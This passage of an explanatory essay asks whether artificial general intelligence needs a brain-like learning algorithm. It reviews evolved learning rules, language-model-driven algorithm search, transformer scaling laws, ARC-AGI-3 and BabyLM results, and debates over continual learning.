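Here *x* and *y* are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons, and *m* is a signal that one dopamine-like neuron broadcasts to a whole layer. If every connection had its own *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*, a layer linking 64 neurons to 64 others would need 16,384 coefficients, four for each of its 4,096 connections. The team instead gave each of the 128 neurons four coefficients, 512 in total, and multiplied the sender's by the receiver's to get the values for each connection.

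The network had to find its way through random mazes while seeing only the squares around it. It started each maze with random connections and had eight attempts. In mazes of 15 by 15 and 21 by 21 squares, it did better than a standard memory network, even though its evolved description had only 1,347 numbers and the memory network had over 20,000. The memory network did slightly better in smaller mazes, probably because they required less long-term memory. The evolved network's performance fell considerably without the broadcast signal.

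Wang's result supports the idea that a short inherited description can control a larger learning network, since those 1,347 numbers governed 5,120 changing values. But the search ran for at least 15,000 generations, with 360 candidates per generation and 12 mazes per candidate, or about 65 million simulated lifetimes. Nobody could run that many lifetimes of a network the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights in 2020.

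### Can evolution prepare a network to learn?

Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, used a process closer to natural selection than the genomic bottleneck experiment did. They trained each network briefly with backpropagation, scored it, and let the best ones reproduce. The offspring inherited their parents' weights from before training, with small random changes. Selection therefore favoured networks that could learn quickly.

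One task was to learn facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. Networks with random starting weights needed an average of 1,597 passes through the data. After 4,000 generations, the evolved network needed 148, although before training it did no better than its ancestors. In this case, evolution had made the network learn the facts faster without storing them in its starting weights.

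With 100 networks per generation and 100 passes for each, evolution used about 40 million passes. Training a network from the evolved weights saved 1,449 passes, so someone would have to train nearly 28,000 networks from them to save as many passes as the search used. In natural selection, billions of animals can benefit from such a search.

The experiment also has weaknesses. Midler and Vazquez tested the evolved network on the same task it had evolved for, so they haven't shown that it had become a better learner in general. Every run from the evolved weights took exactly 148 passes, which suggests the figure describes a single network. On a second task, balancing a pole, networks that evolved this way did no better than untrained ones, while ordinary evolution and ordinary training both reached a perfect score. All the work ran on a laptop, and eLife assessed the evidence as "incomplete".

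### Growing the network first

Hiesinger would object that all these networks start at full size, while a brain has to grow. To grow networks, researchers have built neural developmental programs, in which every neuron runs the same small program that determines where to add neurons or connections. *Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks* (2024) describes a version that continues throughout the network's life. Its networks can start with no connections and form some through spontaneous activity before they receive any task, which resembles the way waves of activity shape a brain before birth. They then rewire themselves according to activity and reward. The networks learned small control tasks, and the ability to rewire helped when the rewards changed.

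An animal also has to function while it is growing. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) describes an evolved generator that takes the neurons' positions and the network's age and produces the connections for that age. Selection favored generators whose networks worked at several stages of development, not just at maturity. Engineers don't face this requirement, since they can leave a machine switched off until they finish building it.

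In CONGA, short for Connectome-Generating, AI-Generating Algorithm, researchers trained a grid of identical simulated cells, each responding to its neighbours, to reproduce measured pathways between regions of the mouse brain. The model did better than a simple linear one only when it was kept small. This is some evidence that brain wiring follows compact growth rules, though a model that matches a mouse brain's wiring may have none of a mouse's abilities. The researchers hope that an evolutionary algorithm could later search among such growth programs for useful networks.

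*Model Connectomes* describes a language model that also inherited its wiring. An outer loop set the model's pattern of connections, and the model then trained on 100 million tokens, or pieces of words, roughly what a child might hear while growing up. It did as well as or better than two closely matched models without inherited wiring. This is a larger test than balancing a pole, but much smaller than the training of current large language models, which uses trillions of tokens.

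### Language models that rewrite the code

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly let language models propose the mutations. The best-known system is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a test that scores the results. Google's Gemini models suggest edits, and the system keeps the programs that score well as examples for later requests. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of the 49 needed since 1969. It also sped up part of Gemini's training code, which cut training time by about 1 per cent.

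That made an existing way of learning more efficient to run. *RLDISCOVER* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to the learning algorithms themselves. It started from working versions of three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, SAC, PPO and DQN, and divided each into components. A language model first changed one component at a time, then combined changes, using notes on what had worked before.

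Testing candidates used the most computing time. Fully training all 230 would have taken about 1,330 hours of graphics-chip time, so the team gave each a short trial and fully trained only a few finalists, which reduced the total to about 87 hours. Chance still made the results hard to interpret: in three runs that differed only in their random starting values, one evolved program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9.

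The evolved programs beat the versions they started from in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with a median gain of 39.8 per cent for SAC. But when the team started from stronger SAC programs published by others, the median gain fell to 2.6 per cent. In one simulated running task, evolution raised the score of the team's own SAC program from 5,094 to 9,054, while a public version scored 11,002 before any evolution. Much of the larger gain may therefore have come from catching up with well-engineered programs written by people.

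The searches found some changes repeatedly. In 16 of the 17 SAC tasks, for example, the winning program used an error measure that gives less weight to extreme mistakes. People can read such a change and understand why it might help, which they can't easily do with DiscoRL's meta-network.

Language models also do AI research outside such searches, by planning experiments, writing code and interpreting the results. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders have reason to be cautious. The figure covers research and development in general and doesn't show how much of the work involved inventing learning algorithms. Even so, if the figure is roughly right, algorithms that people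 write are becoming hard to separate from those that machines find.

### Is this evolution?

The table sorts the main searches by what they varied, how they chose each change and what people gave them to begin with.

| Search | What it varied | How it chose changes | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | Small programs | Random mutation and selection | Basic operations and tasks |
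| Lion | An optimizer's code | Random mutation and selection | A working optimizer and backpropagation |
| Miconi | Starting weights and plasticity | Evolution strategy | The learning rule |
| Wang and colleagues | A rule's coefficients | Evolution strategy | The rule's general form |
| DiscoRL | A learning rule stored as a network | Gradients | The agents' design and backpropagation |
| Li and colleagues | An algorithm's source code | Language-model proposals and selection | A working algorithm |

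AutoML-Zero and Lion came from evolution in the ordinary sense. Evolution strategies are a borderline case, because they score random mutants and then average the results into something close to a gradient. The process that produced DiscoRL is better described as training than as evolution.

Searches guided by language models are probably better described as automated design than as evolution. Like evolution, they generate variants and keep the better ones. But the model that generates the variants has learned from an enormous amount of human code and research, so it can suggest a change because similar changes have helped before, as an engineer would. Natural mutation can't do that.

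It is harder to say which kind of search works best. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a severe lack of comparisons between methods in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* The searches in the table also had very different budgets and starting points. AutoML-Zero started with the least built-in knowledge and used only very small problems, while the searches that produced Lion and DiscoRL relied on backpropagation from the start.

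That reliance could matter in a search for the brain's algorithm, because a language model trained on thousands of papers about backpropagation will probably suggest improvements to backpropagation. Such a model might find the brain's method quickly if it differs only modestly from published ones. If it is very different, blind mutation has the advantage of not favouring familiar ideas, but so far it has been practical only when each test is tiny.

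## Do today's large models show that a brain-like algorithm is unnecessary?

Today's large language models are trained with a short learning algorithm that engineers wrote. The models keep improving as engineers add weights and data, and the algorithm differs in important ways from anything a brain is known to do. If models trained this way reach general intelligence, then general intelligence doesn't require a brain-like algorithm.

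### A few hundred lines of code

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes in information from it in proportion to the exponential of the score. If two earlier tokens score 2 and 0, they contribute in the ratio e<sup>2</sup> to 1, or 88 per cent and 12 per cent. A small ordinary network then processes each token separately. After dozens of layers, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token.

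Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next:

loss = −ln(probability given to the right token)

Suppose the text reads "the cat sat on the mat" and the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.25, so the loss is 1.39. Backpropagation calculates how each weight affected the loss, and the optimizer changes the weights slightly. If the probability of "mat" rises to 0.26, the loss falls to 1.35. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it.

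Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, wrote a teaching program called nanoGPT that does all this in two files of about 300 lines each. It can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The program relies on a large software library to run backpropagation on the chips, and companies add systems for filtering data and a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding. Still, the core is about 600 lines, fewer than the 1,000 that Nielsen thought too few for general intelligence.

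### What more weights and data achieve

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 transformers of different sizes and fitted a formula to their losses:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7 / *D*<sup>0.28</sup>

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The team's largest model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The second term is 0.08 and the third is 0.16 for those values, so the predicted loss is 1.94.

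Ten times as many weights would lower the loss to 1.89, and ten times as much data would lower it to 1.86. Doing both would lower it to 1.81 and would require about 100 times as much computation. With both changes, the model's typical probability for the right token (the geometric mean) would rise from 14 to 16 per cent, and the maximum possible is 18 per cent.

This is scalability in the sense used earlier, though each improvement requires more resources than the last. The formula predicts only the loss, not when a model will learn to do arithmetic or write a working program.

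### How unlike a brain is it?

A transformer learns by backpropagation, which brains probably can't run in its exact form. It can access an exact record of many thousands of earlier words, while a person remembers the gist. Its weights usually stop changing once training ends, and its main training uses no rewards.

Large language models share at least one principle with the brain. They learn by predicting what comes next, and the cortex seems to do the same. The probability a language model assigns to a word also helps predict how long people take to read it. Jenelle Feather, a neuroscientist, told Quanta Magazine that today's AI algorithms resemble parts of a real brain much more closely than earlier models did. Beren Millidge, who has worked on both neuroscience and AI, thinks machine learning has already uncovered much of how the cortex works. If he is right, the success of transformers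 is weaker evidence against the claim that a brain-like algorithm is necessary, because transformers already use some of the brain's algorithm.

However, prediction is a broad principle, and two systems can share it while learning in very different ways. A transformer isn't brain-like by the stricter definition used here, which requires the brain's main learning and decision principles.

### What the Bitter Lesson claims

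People often cite Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, to support making such models bigger. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) bases its argument for general methods, described earlier, on 70 years of AI research. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built their own knowledge of the subject into their systems. This helped for a while, but then progress stalled, and methods based on search or learning overtook theirs as computers became cheaper.

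The essay warns against building systems that work the way researchers believe their own minds work. Researchers did this repeatedly, and Sutton calls it a colossal waste of time. He thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so engineers should build in only the methods that can discover those contents. This counts against programming in rules about space or objects, but not against copying the brain's learning algorithm, because that algorithm would be one of those methods.

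Sutton does not claim that any particular network will reach general intelligence if it gets big enough, or that design is unimportant. He notes that modern vision systems still use convolution and certain built-in invariances. He also wants agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A model trained on most of the world's writing contains much of what people have discovered, so his essay supports such models less than their advocates sometimes suppose.

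### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

A better way to judge these models is to see what they do with tasks they haven't met. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made of small games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level compares the model with the second-best of ten first-time human players:

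score = (human actions / model actions)<sup>2</sup>, up to a maximum of 1

A model that solves a level in 20 actions when the person took 10 therefore scores 25 per cent. The table shows the best official scores during 2026.

| When | Model | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| March, at release | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Before late July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

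The first figure comes from a revision in April; in the original report, Opus 4.6 scored 0.25 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37 per cent. For the last figure, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. In another setup, which preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, it scored 99.9 per cent.

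These results make it hard to maintain that artificial networks have "no way to reason" as a human brain does, at least if reasoning includes working out the rules of an unfamiliar game. The neuroscientist Srikanth Ramaswamy made that claim to Quanta Magazine in 2025.

The games may not be entirely unfamiliar to the models. Opus 5's developers built it after the benchmark's format became public, so they could have trained it on similar puzzles. Such training could explain part of the rise from March to September. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. It did worse than the previous model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Practice on similar games would help a person too, but general intelligence includes coping when the practice doesn't fit. ARC Prize doesn't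 claim that Astra is AGI.

### Fifty million words against ten trillion

Even a very capable model may have needed far more examples than a person does. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, put the number of words a child hears by the age of five at about 50 million. Large models typically train on trillions. For a model that reads 10 trillion words, the ratio is

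10,000,000,000,000 / 50,000,000 = 200,000

At 10 million words a year, a child would need a million years to hear as much.

The scaling formula gives a rough estimate of how well a transformer would do with a child's supply of words. Fifty million words are about 67 million tokens, which makes the data term 2.64. The loss would then be at least 4.33 however many weights the network had, so its typical probability for the right token would be at most 1.3 per cent, compared with Chinchilla's 14 per cent. The estimate is rough because Hoffmann's team fitted the formula to much larger datasets that the models read only once.

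The comparison is unfair to the model in one way, because ten trillion words also teach it chemistry, law and dozens of languages, none of which a five-year-old knows. The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, is a fairer test because it concentrates on language. Entrants train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. One of the main tests, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

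Bazin and colleagues found that the best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81 per cent with 10 million words and 86 per cent with 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90 per cent, and a group's majority answer is right 96 per cent of the time. So the gap in basic grammar is fairly small, and much smaller than you would expect from a factor of 200,000.

Some details make the result less impressive. GPT-BERT won in 2024, when entrants could show a model the same text as often as they liked. The organizers later limited models to ten passes, which for 100 million words still allows a billion words of reading. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that they still don't limit computation. GPT-BERT also learned partly by filling in blanks with the help of the words after them, which a listening child can't do. A version of GPT-2 that only predicted the next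 word scored 75 per cent with 100 million words.

Models do worse on the rarer constructions that linguists argue about. After being trained on 10 million words, GPT-2 scored 65 per cent on a test of these constructions and barely beat guessing on how to form questions. Increasing the training text to as much as 50 million words didn't improve its results on questions. Bazin and colleagues also found that models learned no more consistently from transcribed speech to children than from Wikipedia. They conclude that children and language models learn in different ways, but not that children must be born with rules specific to language.

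*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new BabyLM round with a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. This should help show whether methods tuned to English work in other languages.

### Is the child really short of data?

Yann LeCun, who helped to invent convolutional networks, points out that children see as well as hear. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry one byte a second, the total is

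16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10<sup>14</sup> bytes

That is about as much data as 30 trillion tokens of text. LeCun uses this calculation to argue that text alone doesn't provide enough data for human-level intelligence, but it also weakens the claim that children learn from very little. But those 10<sup>14</sup> bytes can't explain how children learn grammar, because children born blind learn to speak well without any of them.

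Another reply is that evolution did much of the training. As Quanta Magazine points out, comparing the energy use of brains and artificial networks depends on whether hundreds of millions of years of evolution count as training. The same is true of comparing how much data they need. But the genome limits how much evolution can have passed on. At about one bit per letter and five letters per word, 10 trillion words hold 50 trillion bits, nearly 8,000 times as many as the whole human genome. Children therefore can't inherit nearly as many facts as a model learns from its training text.

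They could inherit a better way to learn. A good starting architecture, or a tendency to attend to voices, might take few bits to encode and greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Evolution did something like this for the networks in Midler and Vazquez's experiment, described earlier. If evolution's contribution was of this kind, then the reply supports the main point of those who want to find the brain's algorithm, which is that something short in the genome makes learning efficient and transformers don't have it. A machine doesn't necessarily need it, because engineers can make up for a poor start with more data where the data exist, as they have done so far.

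### Learning after the training is over

People keep learning all their lives. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and notes that a language model ordinarily starts a new conversation with no memory of the last one. Developers can update the weights later, but they have to turn everyday use into good training examples and prevent new learning from damaging what the model has already learned.

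Within a single conversation a model can learn from its context window, the text it can consult as it works. To see how this is possible without changing any weights, suppose the window contains two examples, 3 → 6 and 5 → 10, followed by 4 → ?. A learner with one weight, *w*, that starts at zero could take one step of gradient descent with a step size of 1/34:

*w* = (3 × 6 + 5 × 10) / 34 = 2

Its answer for 4 is then 8. A simplified form of attention can get the same answer directly. It multiplies 4 by each example's input to get 12 and 20, uses these as the weights on the example outputs, and divides by 34:

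(12 × 6 + 20 × 10) / 34 = 8

The network behaves as if it had updated *w*, though its own weights stay the same. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 that transformers can imitate a few such updates.

Byrnes, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, accepts that result but thinks a few steps are nowhere near enough. A brain changes its synapses over years, and each change builds on earlier ones. He compares a 15-year-old with the world expert that person has become 20 years later, and says no system of notes could have given the teenager the expert's ability. He thinks real continual learning produces new ways of understanding information, which notes and longer context windows only preserve.

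Byrnes proposes removing linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training text, then putting a textbook on the subject in its context window. He predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the book. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must already understand matrices and how to multiply them. A transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to build up these ideas, and it has to start again with each new token because its weights haven't changed.

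The best reply in the discussion below his essay is that a model can work out one idea, explain it in words that suit its own early layers, and read the explanation back as the starting point for the next idea. Reinforcement learning could train it to write these explanations well. Byrnes answers that the model's notes are only a longer textbook, and that a reader who can't understand the textbook won't understand the notes either.

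His answer is too quick, because the notes, unlike the textbook, could be written for that reader, one small step at a time. Writing steps down already helps models with long calculations. But he may be right that concepts are harder to pass on this way than intermediate results, and nobody has run the linear algebra test.

The games provide some evidence about shorter periods. In the official setup, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the model could keep its reasoning and summarize old context, it solved all six levels of a game where no leading model had got past the first in the official setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the overall scores as 7.8 per cent without these settings and 38.3 per cent with them. That is nearly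 a fivefold rise, compared with the tripling in OpenAI's title, so the two figures may not cover the same games.

Either way, some of the apparent inability to learn was an imposed loss of memory. But a game is far shorter than a career, and its rules are far simpler than a new branch of mathematics. Byrnes would also expect a model to do well when it can recombine ideas it already has, and he thinks this explains most of what language models achieve. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol has proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. That would be remarkable for a system without real understanding of anything new, but a new proof doesn't necessarily require new concepts.

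Some researchers are trying to move what a model learns in its context into its weights. In February 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI published Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of weight changes for the main model. Byrnes doesn't count this as continual learning, because it hasn't shown the open-ended growth he means by the term.

Ordinary benchmarks can't settle this question, because a model can score well without learning anything from the test. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) presents a benchmark that separates a model's initial ability from its improvement with experience. A system that rises from 40 to 70 per cent over a series of tasks has a lower average than one that scores 80 per cent throughout, but it has learned more.

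### Goals and the physical world

Sutton objects to what the models learn from. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an animal acts and finds out what happens. He argued that without a goal, no action is right or wrong, so ordinary life provides nothing to learn from.

This describes the first stage of training well but the later stage less well, because reinforcement learning gives a model goals, such as writing a proof that passes a checker or a program that runs. The model tries many approaches, and training reinforces the ones that work. But this happens mostly before release, on tasks that companies have chosen, whereas Sutton wants a machine that learns from whatever happens to it for as long as it runs.

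LeCun has long argued that systems that produce one token at a time will go wrong on long tasks. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake, the chance of getting through 500 tokens without one is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or less than 1 per cent. This assumes a model can't recover from a mistake. Current models often correct their own errors, which is why they can complete proofs and games that take many thousands of tokens.

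LeCun's other objection is harder to answer. Much of what people know about the physical world, such as how a full cup behaves when someone tips it, isn't in any text. He thinks a machine has to learn this by predicting what will happen in the world, preferably in terms of abstract features, because nobody can predict details like the motion of every leaf on a tree. Transformers can also train on images and video, so the objection applies more to using language as the main source of knowledge than to transformers themselves.

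### What brain-inspired programmes have produced

The Thousand Brains Project is one of several groups that have tried to supply what they think today's large models lack. It grew out of Jeff Hawkins's theory of the cortex, and its system, Monty, is built from repeated modules, each loosely modelled on a cortical column. A module moves a sensor over an object and stores what the sensor detects at each location. In *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025), Leadholm, Clay and colleagues tested Monty on recognizing household objects and identifying their orientation. It learned new objects without forgetting old ones, and needed much less computation than the vision transformer they compared it with. These are real advantages, but the task is narrow, and the test did not include language or planning.

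In 2025 LeCun's team at Meta applied his approach to robots. They trained V-JEPA 2 to predict the abstract features of missing parts of videos, then trained it on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict the effects of actions. A robot arm that planned with it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of attempts, compared with 15 per cent for Octo, a model trained to imitate robot demonstrations. But V-JEPA 2 was first trained on over a million hours of video, more than 60 times what a four-year-old has seen. It also uses transformers and backpropagation, so the result supports LeCun's choice of what to predict but isn't evidence for the brain's learning rule.

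Sutton and his colleagues at the University of Alberta have concentrated on continual learning. In 2024 they trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to distinguish two kinds of ImageNet photograph. With ordinary backpropagation, the networks got 89 per cent right on an early task but only 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about as well as a network with no hidden layers. When the team kept resetting a few little-used neurons, the networks went on learning well. The fix adds only a few lines to backpropagation, which suggests that at least this part of the problem doesn't need a brain-like algorithm. Sutton's broader design for a continually learning agent, OaK, was still a plan without test results when he presented it in 2025.

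Sapient Intelligence's *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) is a caution against crediting a model's success to its brain-inspired design. It has a slow part and a fast part, inspired by the different speeds at which brain regions work. With 27 million weights and about 1,000 training examples, it reportedly solved 40 per cent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, an earlier benchmark that uses still pictures. The benchmark's organizers measured 32 per cent on hidden puzzles, still very good for such a small network. When they replaced the brain-inspired design with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score dropped by only about five percentage points. Most of the benefit came from having the network revise its answer several times. Later that year, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau got a higher score with a simpler network of 7 million weights, without using biology to justify its design.

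These programmes have shown that small or unusual systems can learn some things from less data. None has matched large language models across a wide range of tasks, and in the clearest comparison the brain-inspired part contributed little.

### Unnecessary, less efficient or unable?

It is possible to accept all this evidence and still reach three different conclusions about the brain's algorithm.

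Some people think a brain-like algorithm is unnecessary. The neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris told Quanta Magazine that AI is "discovering new routes to intelligence" rather than re-creating human biology. The leading AI companies have in effect bet on this view. Byrnes says that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, considers it at least possible that longer context windows will be enough for continual learning. The rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 supports this view. One of Byrnes's critics also supports it by arguing that models may need few new concepts to automate AI research, because people have already worked out most of the relevant mathematics and statistics.

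A more modest conclusion is that a brain-like algorithm would do the same things with less data and computation. Byrnes argues in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* that a machine running the brain's learning algorithm should need about as much data as a person does. He also expects it to need less computation than a simulated brain, since a program can leave out how the cells work. In 2025 he guessed that one gaming graphics card might be enough to train human-level AGI. The BabyLM results give good reason to think that people learn language more efficiently than transformers do. They don't show how much of that advantage a machine could have, because nobody has built a brain-like algorithm yet.

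Byrnes holds the strongest view, that language models will never be able to do some things people can, such as founding a company and building it up without help or developing a new science from nothing. Ramaswamy expects biological detail to play a large part in giving machines humanlike reasoning. LeCun and Sutton, whom people often count as supporters of the brain's algorithm, also think today's language models will fall short. But they propose changing what a machine predicts or when it learns, and both are willing to do this with backpropagation.

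Even Byrnes thinks a program that learns continually may use gradient descent or temporal-difference learning, as existing programs do. He would lose his best example of something language models can't do if a model passed his linear algebra test. Engineers might be able to fix a failure just by letting the model keep training on the textbook overnight.
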